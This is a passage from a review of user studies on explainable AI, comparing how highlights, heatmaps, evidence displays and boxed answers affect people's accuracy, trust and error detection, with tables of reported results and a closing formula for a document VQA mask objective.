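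Pointing can also help people search satellite or medical images, where a target may be small and easy to miss. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, report that experts typically reject boxes drawn around suspicious regions. The researchers instead shaded regions by the classifier's confidence, and people and the classifier together did better with shading than with boxes.

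Time pressure can make pointing useful too. *What can AI do for me* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the question appears word by word and players try to answer before it ends. The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off independently: the model's guesses, highlighted words in the question, and extracts from related texts. One of the eight combinations was no help. Thirty experts answered 1,983 questions and thirty novices answered 600.

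Highlights and extracts each improved accuracy for both groups. Experts gained most from highlights and novices from extracts, plausibly because an expert already knows what a highlighted clue refers to, while a novice needs an extract to explain it. The extracts could also reveal the answer, because they came from texts about the model's top guess.

### Explanations that supply a missing fact

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested explanations containing only content. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact that participants might not know, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat.

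Three different questions tested each fact. Participants answered the first without help, the second with whatever help the condition offered, and the third without help again. The second answer therefore measured the immediate benefit and the third measured learning. The researchers expressed both as a share of the possible improvement,

$$c = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}},$$

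where "before" and "after" are proportions of correct answers. Someone who goes from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. If performance drops, the denominator is "before" instead.

The three experiments had 251, 268 and 221 participants, who each answered some questions with the simulated AI's help and others without it. On questions without help, participants learned only whether their answer had been right. The table gives the no-help figures from the same experiment in brackets.

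| Help from the simulated AI | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 (0.167) | 0.206 (0.189) |
| Both, after the person's own first answer | 0.391 (0.110) | 0.121 (0.157) |
| Explanation only | 0.422 (0.158) | 0.342 (0.138) |

All three kinds of help improved the immediate answers, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than no help. A replication with new participants found the same pattern. Gajos and Mamykina think that people given a recommendation can ignore the explanation, while people given only the explanation have to work out which meal it supports.

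The immediate benefit partly reflects leakage. Each explanation mentioned only the fact that decided the question, and the AI was always right, so a participant could, for example, just pick the meal with the avocado. Leakage explains the learning result less easily, because the third question showed different meals and came without an explanation. People had evidently remembered the fact and applied it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations (0.388) than those who enjoy it less (0.255).

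The researchers never tested a wrong explanation. Someone who doesn't know which foods contain fat would have trouble noticing the AI's mistakes, so the benefit could be much smaller with an AI that makes them.

### Evidence for and against each option

The explanations in the nutrition study all supported one answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems instead present evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person. Miller calls this evaluative AI and accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. For a bill with several figures on it, such a system might mark each figure that could be the total and show the evidence for and against it.

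Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature supported a price category over the other two:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{feature, if the category is right})}{P(\text{feature, if another category is right})}.$$

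A positive value counts in favour of the category and a negative value counts against it. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence on that category. A second group saw the same evidence without learning which category it concerned. A third group saw the evidence on all three categories but not the prediction. The experiment had 302 participants and used 12 houses, half of which the model got wrong.

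| What participants saw | Right answer when the model was right | Same error when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence on all three options | 76% | 53% |

The 59% recovery rate on correct predictions is far below CoExVQA's 88%, even though participants chose from only three answers. In a smaller study, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices and found that those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it and relied on the features of the house. They suggest that people struggled to connect unlabelled evidence to an option, whereas in the nutrition study the connection was easy to see.

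Evidence on all three options led to the best decisions overall, but it could mislead. For one house whose true price category was "high", all the evidence pointed to "medium", and every participant who saw it chose "medium". The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether any of the displays improved decisions.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included a group that got no help. 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the individual's income was above the median. The evidence showed, in charts and words, which facts counted for a high income and which counted against it. The estimates were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

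| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

None of the differences in score were significant, but all three groups with evidence were slower than the control group. The last row is the closest to Miller's proposal. Only 57 of the 91 participants in that group opened the evidence for every individual, so many decisions were made with little or no use of it. The model could also add little, since it scored 0.178 and unaided people already scored 0.200. With only four estimates per person, the study could have missed a small gain.

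Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no gain in accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The help came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had adjusted to be right 70% of the time. People who could explore evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as people without help. Those who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

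Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a change in how much evidence people demand before saying yes. They measure this threshold as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means that the person says yes more readily. All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 to 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero.

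They conclude that people given only evidence keep the standards they would apply without help. This may be right, but the standard error was 0.06, so the true change could be a drop of about 0.2, as large as the drop with a plain recommendation.

People may like getting information without a recommendation even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, participants ranked an AI summary of information as more effective than no AI support. However, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The proposal is still being developed. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes basing it on formal models of argument.

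### Why recovery can be high when gains are small

CoExVQA's participants recovered 88% of the answers that the model had got right, yet heatmaps of faces and single-colour highlights in reviews barely improved on unaided work. These findings are compatible because the 88% measures performance with an explanation, not the improvement over working without one. People answer about 94% of DocVQA questions from the plain page, so recovery could be high even with a useless explanation. In the first study of fake reviews, highlights helped even though people who saw them were right less than 62% of the time.

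The choice of tasks makes the contrast look sharper. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which models emulate people, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which models discover patterns that people miss, such as the signs of a fake review. Researchers measuring improvement usually choose the second kind, because people need little help with the first. Reading an answer from a page is a task of the first kind, in which people recover the answer at a high rate and have little room to improve.

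This ceiling limits what any explanation can add on DocVQA, but it doesn't account for the small gains elsewhere. People guessing ages were off by 10 years, and people judging reviews were at chance while the model was right 87% of the time, so both groups had plenty of room to improve. In the income study, the model was hardly better than the people it was supposed to help, which probably limited the gains.

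Heatmaps might also fail because they mark what people look at anyway. This is plausible for faces, since people notice the eyes without a heatmap, but Chu and colleagues did not record where unaided participants looked, and their written guide helped even though it named the same areas. The idea does not account well for the results with reviews, because few people would pick out "Chicago" as suspicious, and highlighting such words still helped little.

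The difference between finding something and knowing what it means fits more of the results. Suppose that a person has to find the relevant part of the input, with probability $f$, and then interpret it correctly, with probability $j$. Ignoring lucky guesses, unaided accuracy is $fj$. An explanation that always points to the right place raises $f$ to 1 but leaves $j$ unchanged, so the gain is

$$j - fj = (1-f)\,j.$$

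For a face, $f$ is close to 1, so pointing adds almost nothing, however poor people are at estimating age from wrinkles. In a fake review, people may overlook the telling words, but $j$ is also low because they don't know what those words indicate, which limits the gain from pointing. On a DocVQA page, $f$ and $j$ are both close to 1, so pointing can't add much. The gain could be large for a long contract, where the right clause is hard to find but easy to read.

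The best evidence for this account is the comparison between one and two colours of highlighting. The highlighted words were the same in both, but accuracy improved only when people knew which answer each word supported. Part of that improvement may have come from the highlights revealing the model's prediction. The nutrition study is also consistent with this account, since its explanations gave people the knowledge they needed to interpret what they saw. By contrast, the gains in form digitisation and visual search came from tasks where finding the right place is a large part of the work.

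None of these experiments varied both difficulties on the same material. Researchers could do this for documents by asking the same questions about single pages and hundred-page files, with and without the box, and recording accuracy and time. On single pages, a correct box would probably save time and leave accuracy about the same, as highlights did in the study of abstracts and product reviews.

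## Experiments that show the prediction and ask people to spot errors

In an explanation-only test, people don't see the model's answer. A misplaced box may lead them to copy the wrong text, but the test can't show whether they would have believed a wrong answer that came with that box. Users of a document system normally see the answer, so an explanation that makes errors look right could harm them. To measure whether explanations have this effect, researchers have to show people a prediction with its explanation and ask whether the prediction is right.

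Two rates matter in such an experiment: how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones. The difference between them,

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who guesses or accepts everything. An explanation can raise both rates equally and leave $J$ unchanged. People have then become more trusting but no better at telling right from wrong. In CoExVQA's judging task, where participants saw the answer, $J$ was 0.88 − 0.09 = 0.79, which is far higher than in most experiments of this kind.

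### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation, with 50 crowd workers in each study. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to similar patches of training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges these matches as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The photographs showed either birds, which most people can't identify by species, or varied subjects from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Participants saw the explanation for a prediction but not the name of the predicted category, so they had to judge from the explanation rather than what they knew about birds.

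In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time and said how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Explanation and photographs | Agreement: right predictions accepted | Agreement: wrong predictions accepted | Distinction: success when model right | Distinction: success when model wrong |
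|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. $J$ ranged from 0.02 for BagNet on ImageNet to 0.20 for ProtoPNet. In the distinction task, participants picked the right prediction about 40% of the time overall, and hardly more often than chance when the model was wrong.

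Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong, which they call confirmation bias. Participants clearly couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones. But it is unclear whether the explanations caused the trust, because some participants may tend to say yes and no group judged predictions without explanations. The category names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge, and the researchers compared their results with chance instead.

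The participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps tried to pick the correct category and also guessed which of the four categories the model had chosen. For birds that the model got wrong, they identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps evidently contained some information about what the model would predict, but almost none about whether it was right.

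People still valued the explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Labels that people can check against a photograph

When people can see the model's label, they can compare it with the photograph and may not need an explanation. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject a model's labels for photographs. Participants first read a definition of the category and saw three examples of it. They then saw the photograph, the label and the model's confidence score. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other groups saw one kind of explanation.

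Two of the explanations were heatmaps of the classifier, one from Grad-CAM and one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the classifier's confidence. A third heatmap came from software that marks the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last kind of help was three similar photographs from the predicted category, called nearest neighbours.

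A third of the test photographs had right labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool the classifier. The table gives the share of people's verdicts that were correct across all the photographs, followed by the shares of right and wrong labels that people accepted on the unaltered ones.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet: correct verdicts | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | Dog breeds: correct verdicts | Dog breeds: right / wrong labels accepted |
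|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 86% / 39% | 61.7% | 75% / 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89% / 41% | 60.6% | 78% / 61% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 87% / 40% | 56.7% | 79% / 68% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 84% / 40% | 61.7% | 71% / 54% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89% / 37% | 57.2% | 80% / 67% |

On ImageNet, heatmaps made almost no difference. The heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. Similarly, a random heatmap barely changed people's age guesses in the experiment by Chu and colleagues. Nearest neighbours helped more, because people can use them to spot an error. For example, if the model labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks.

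No explanation improved people's verdicts on dog breeds, and two made them significantly worse. With nearest neighbours, people accepted 5 percentage points more of the right labels but also 9 points more of the wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the photographs often showed a breed so similar to the true one that a layperson can't tell them apart. Heatmaps often marked only a broad area of the dog's body.

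These percentages depend on how many wrong labels the researchers included. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of correct verdicts is

$$V = a\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) + (1-a)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

When $a$ is high, the first term dominates, so anything that makes people accept more labels will improve $V$. Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and reweighted their results to match the mix of easy and hard photographs in the original collections. On dogs, nearest neighbours had been harmful when the test contained many errors, but after this reweighting, which left few errors, they did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence score. The classifier labels about 71% of dog photographs correctly and confidently. People shown nearest neighbours accepted 97% of these labels, while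 people shown only the confidence score accepted 87%.

Heatmaps also do better in the reweighted figures, where they raised the share of correct verdicts on ImageNet from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. The classifier was ResNet-34, a small network from the mid-2010s that is right about 73% of the time. With a more accurate classifier, the reweighted figures would even more strongly favour anything that encourages people to accept predictions. But an average that improves because people reject fewer predictions is a poor sign for anyone who needs to catch the remaining errors.

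### Predicting failure before seeing the answer

Several studies of visual question answering asked people to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before they saw it. As in an explanation-only test, people can't accept the model's answer because they haven't seen it, but they can still overestimate the model.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues collected 28,000 responses from 280 crowd workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 photographs and predicted whether the model would answer correctly for each. Workers were right 62.7% of the time, slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. Seeing heatmaps or the model's confidence levels made no significant difference. Telling workers after each of 50 practice trials whether the model had been right raised their later accuracy by 13 percentage points.

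Feedback helped even more when workers had to predict the model's exact answer, raising their accuracy from 21% to 51%. They learned, for example, that the model answers "What time is it?" with a time of day such as "daytime" and is bad at counting people. Adding explanations did not raise their accuracy further. The model's habits become visible only over many photographs, and each heatmap shows where the model attended in just one.

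Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) reported a more favourable result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. They divided 90 people into six groups. One group saw no explanations, and each of the others saw heatmaps, heatmaps they could redraw, outlines of objects, labelled boxes with written descriptions, or all of these. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

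All the explanation groups predicted the model's success and failure better than the control group, but the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). This result calls for caution because the test seems to treat more than 10,000 predictions as independent, although only 15 people in each group made them. Some explanations also included descriptions that people had written for the photographs, which gave participants information the model never had. Still, participants did not get worse at predicting when the model was right, so they hadn't merely become more pessimistic.

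Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. Alipour and colleagues found that explanations helped people anticipate errors on average, but those rated most helpful misled people about those errors.

A finding by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, may explain this. People expect a right answer when the heatmap covers the part of the picture that matters. The researchers measured this by comparing heatmaps with the regions that people had sharpened in the experiment by Das and colleagues. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so the cue that people relied on was almost no help in telling right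 answers from wrong ones. For example, the model attends to the truck when asked what kind of truck a picture shows, but answers "pickup" when it is a dump truck.

People correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 57.2% of the time without heatmaps and 56.9% with them. When the researchers trained a network to imitate the regions that people choose, the correlation between its heatmaps and those regions rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so a more humanlike heatmap still didn't reliably indicate a right answer.

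An "error map", which marks the areas that a separate network associates with failure, worked better. Two combinations of error maps and improved heatmaps raised people's accuracy to about 60%. With one of them, people anticipated 60% of the model's failures instead of 49%, but correctly predicted its successes 60% of the time instead of 64%. The network behind the error maps could predict failure with about 70% accuracy, so a plain warning from it might have helped people more than a map they had to interpret.

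Newer work on image classifiers has found small differences between types of heatmap. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 166 graduates in computing and communication technology. Participants saw three photographs from a category, each with its heatmap. They estimated how often the classifier gets that category right and marked which of six other photographs they thought it would classify correctly.

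| Heatmap | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures. But trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking people which heatmaps they trust would not have revealed the better method. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven automatic scores but was not the most useful to people.

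Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, and their participants' error rates are high enough to raise doubts about the result. The classifier, ResNet-50, is a larger network from the same family as the one that is right on 73% of ImageNet photographs. Unless the test photographs were unusually hard, someone who always predicted that the classifier was right would have been wrong less than 30% of the time, which is less often than any of the three groups.

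### Wrong answers about text that people can read

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested whether people who doubt an answer about a text look it up. Each of the 136 participants judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to questions about short passages. The whole passage was on the screen, so they could check the answers. Most of the answers came from BERT, a language model released in 2018. In some groups, other people had written the answers and explanations, but participants believed that everything came from an AI.

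Participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%), so $J$ was about 0.47. They could have found every mistake by reading about 150 words.

One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". According to the passage, his successors did posthumously declare him the dynasty's founder, but the title it mentions is "Khagan". Someone who checks whether the answer appears in the passage will find it there and may stop checking.

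The researchers compared several kinds of highlighting and written explanation, using a separate set of questions for each. Integrated gradients and conservative LRP both score how much each word contributed to the model's answer.

| What participants saw with the answer and passage | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| **Questions for highlighting** | |
| Nothing | 79.2% |
| The answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |
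| Words that people chose | 71.9% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| **Questions for written explanations** | |
| Nothing | 72.5% |
| Clarifications that people wrote | 76.7% |
| Sentences taken from the passage | 67.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 67.5% |

Highlighting the answer in the passage is the closest of these to CoExVQA's red box, and people who saw the highlight did 7.5 points worse than people who saw none. Each group had about 15 people, so this difference and all the others in the table could easily be chance. The experiment gives no sign that pointing to an answer helps people check it, though it can't show that highlighting does harm.

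People rated the human highlights as much more helpful than those from integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, but gave fewer correct verdicts with them. Participants who gave higher helpfulness ratings tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues didn't calculate these correlations separately for wrong answers. But only 29 of the 290 mistaken verdicts rejected a right answer, so the differences in participants' scores must come mostly from how many wrong answers they accepted. The link with trust is partly due to the design, because half of the answers were wrong and suspicious participants were bound to do well.

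*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", reports a cleaner comparison. A language model writes out its reasoning, marks the key facts in the question, and gives matching colours to the places where its reasoning uses them. The researchers took 120 such responses, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each without the colours, so the two groups of participants read exactly the same words.

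The 63 participants, all students, judged ten responses each to arithmetic or reading questions. They had at most two minutes for each.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| $J$ | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |

Highlights made people faster and more trusting, but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The increase in accepted wrong answers is probably real. If the reported spreads are between participants and the groups were about equal in size, the increase is 2.6 times its standard error. The improvement on right answers is only 0.9 times its standard error, so it could well be chance.

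Highlighting may mislead people by making one part of the checking easy. In an arithmetic problem, the colours show that the model used each number in the question, but not whether it added two numbers it should have multiplied. Someone with two minutes may be reassured by the colours and not check the arithmetic.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve verdicts in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. By the formula for $V$, the benefit outweighs the harm if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. At an accuracy of 90%, highlights would raise the share of correct verdicts from 78.2% to 81.5%. However, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be correct 90% of the time. People check the model to catch the other 10%, and they would miss 45% of those errors with highlights and 28% without them.

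The responses came from models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Current models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, so users have less practice spotting them and more reason to trust what they read. It is still unknown whether highlights mislead people more or less under those conditions.

### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the picture

Some of these results look contradictory. Explanations helped people anticipate failures in the study by Alipour and colleagues, but led people to accept more wrong labels in the experiment with dogs. Romy Müller, who also led the experiments with fragments of lighthouses and dining rooms, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). She found that the maps sometimes helped people but often had no effect or even made their performance worse, and that the choice of saliency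 method had surprisingly little influence.

The task mattered more. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting whether it will be right, explanations helped mostly when the AI was wrong. They helped less often in tasks about the picture, such as classifying it, and then mostly when the AI was right.

This pattern makes sense if people initially expect the AI to be right. A heatmap on an irrelevant part of the picture then gives them a reason to change their minds, while a sensible heatmap only confirms what they assumed. When people have to classify the picture themselves, a heatmap can help by showing them where to look, but usually only if the model has found the right place. CoExVQA's explanation-only test was a task of this second kind, so based on the review, one would expect a benefit when the model's prediction was right.

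When people see a model's answer, some judge it by whether the model seems to have looked in a sensible place, while others work out the answer themselves and compare. The first group may be satisfied by a heatmap that covers the right dog, even if the breed is wrong, and the second group needs to know something about dogs. This may be why explanations don't reliably expose errors even in experiments that ask directly about the AI.

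### Why people spotted CoExVQA's errors

By comparison, CoExVQA's participants did very well, accepting only 3 of 34 wrong answers. An important reason is that people can check boxed text by reading it. In the example of the $1,000.00 bill total, anyone can see that the box doesn't contain that figure. A heatmap on a bird's wing also shows where to look, but someone who doesn't know the species can't tell whether the wing supports the prediction.

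CoExVQA's design makes this check more dependable, because a misplaced box nearly always means a wrong answer. Participants rated the boxes much lower when the answer was wrong, so they evidently noticed the misplaced ones. The heatmaps in Ray and colleagues' study gave people no comparable sign that an answer was wrong.

But readable text can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the study by Pafla and colleagues could also read everything they needed, and they accepted 48% of the wrong answers. The two studies probably showed different kinds of errors. The wrong answer "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" is in the right passage and sounds like a title, while most of CoExVQA's errors come from looking in the wrong part of the page. A wrong box around another date or another company's name would be harder to reject than one around a blank area. CoExVQA's judging task had only two wrong pages,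 so the result depends heavily on which kind of error they contained.

The explanations may also have helped less than the high $J$ suggests. Participants could have worked out the answer from the page, compared it with the model's and ignored the box. Indrehus and colleagues could test this by removing the box and heatmap for half the participants, as the highlighting experiment did with the colours.

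A stronger model would make the task harder. Its remaining errors would more often be plausible, such as a subtotal given instead of a total, and the box around the subtotal would contain the figure the model gave. General-purpose models often give the right answer but misplace the box, so people who had learned to distrust misplaced boxes would reject correct answers.

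## What "actionable" can mean, in theory and in measurement

Suppose a company's document system reads a total of $10,646 on a supplier's invoice, compares it with an order for $10,596 and rejects the invoice. On the screen, a red box surrounds the total. A clerk could use the box to find the total or to check that the system read it correctly. The supplier could use it to work out how to get paid. Researchers have defined useful explanations in terms of each of these uses, and an explanation can serve one but fail at another.

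### Recovering an answer, checking it or changing it

Indrehus and colleagues call an explanation actionable if a person can recover the answer from it. They list this aim separately from two others, finding out whether people could verify CoExVQA's predictions and whether they could notice its failures. In their conclusion, however, they write that the explanations are actionable, "which aids both error identification and answer verification". That doesn't follow, because a clerk can recover an answer by copying a figure out of a box even if nothing shows that the figure is the total.

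*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI advises someone on a decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which are hard to solve but whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

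If a drawn path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another path. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to pick the nearest. They expect that showing the path to one exit would not help much, and that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. A page with several amounts poses the same difficulty, because a box around one amount doesn't rule out the others.

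As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage. In the remaining three, the team beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

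They say a highlighted passage can be enough for some tasks, including factual questions about a trusted text. For example, a sentence stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to answer where he was born. This is encouraging for document systems, but people do not always check an answer when they can. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, participants accepted 48% of wrong answers even though they could see the whole passage.

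Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the model's answer matters more than whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. If they are right, CoExVQA's strict limit on what the model can read helps the clerk little. A box drawn afterwards by software that searched the page for the answer would be just as easy to check. The limit is more useful to a developer who wants to know why the system fails.

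*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to "identify actions to take to change the decision". The paper's field is algorithmic recourse, which concerns what people can do about an automated decision that goes against them, such as a refused loan. In one of its scenarios, a model predicts that Tanya, an employee who works overtime and gets on badly with her colleagues, will resign. A counterfactual explanation describes how her record would have to differ for the model to predict that she will stay. A directive explanation also recommends steps for making those changes.

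Most DocVQA questions don't involve this kind of action, since someone who asks for the date on a letter isn't trying to change it. It becomes relevant when a decision depends on the answer. If the box on the invoice surrounds a printed total of $10,596, the supplier can point out that the system misread it. If the printed total really is $10,646, the box shows where the figure came from, but not whether the supplier should send a corrected invoice or ask the buyer to amend the order.

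### Ratings and stand-in tasks

Singh and colleagues turned their definition into seven statements for people to rate. The two about acting cover whether the information lets people identify a feasible action and whether it lets them break that action into steps. The other five cover whether the information is clear, gives reasons for the decision, fits the person's circumstances, is socially appropriate and lets the person correct misunderstandings. The supplier with the misread invoice could rate the box highly for letting them correct a misunderstanding.

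To test the questionnaire, the researchers had 82 people choose the more actionable explanation from each pair they saw, while 83 others rated the same explanations on the seven statements. People found directive explanations the most actionable. The two sets of judgements agreed, so the questionnaire seems to capture what people mean by "actionable". But the loans and jobs were hypothetical and nobody tried to change a decision, so Singh and colleagues describe the result as perceived actionability. Tanya might rate a plan to cut her overtime as highly actionable and then find that her manager won't allow it.

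Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people have understood. In their study of time series, Baer and colleagues split 200 people into four groups and varied how correct their heatmaps were. The heatmaps overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the chart that determined the AI's decision. People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

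People's ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. This was an exploratory analysis with about 50 people in each group, so exactly how correct the heatmaps must be is uncertain. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because users of a real system can't tell how correct its explanations are, and so can't tell whether their own impressions are reliable. Some participants also predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used, so good performance on one task didn't guarantee that they had grasped the rule.

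Buçinca and colleagues had already found that people's preferences reversed when the task changed from predicting an AI to making a decision with its help. Their accuracy figures show a further problem with the prediction task. The 183 people who predicted the AI and the 65 who made decisions with explanations saw the same two kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
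| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding, AI right: accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, AI wrong: accuracy | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. But in the decision task, people who saw similar meals were 15 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. An explanation-only test could miss such a difference between two box designs because, like the prediction task, it doesn't measure the final decision.

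In the decision study, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation, and 74% when it also gave an explanation. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so people who read the explanations did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation.

In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely.

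### Sufficient for whom?

Recovery depends on sufficiency, and Souibgui and colleagues wrote sufficiency into the training of DocVXQA. Their starting point is the objective

$$\min\; \beta\, I(X; X\odot M) - I(X\odot M; Y).$$

Here $X$ is the page, $Y$ is the correct answer and $M$ is the mask, which gives each part of the page a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). Multiplying each part by its value gives the masked page, $X\odot M$. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

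The term $I(X; X\odot M)$ is large when the masked page still reveals most of the original, so minimising it pushes the mask to hide as much as possible. The term $I(X\odot M; Y)$ is large when the answer can be recovered from the masked page, and it has a minus sign, so training pushes it up. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of hiding relative to keeping the answer recoverable.

Neither term is easy to calculate for images. Souibgui and colleagues rewrite the second one as

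$$I(X\odot M; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X\odot M),$$

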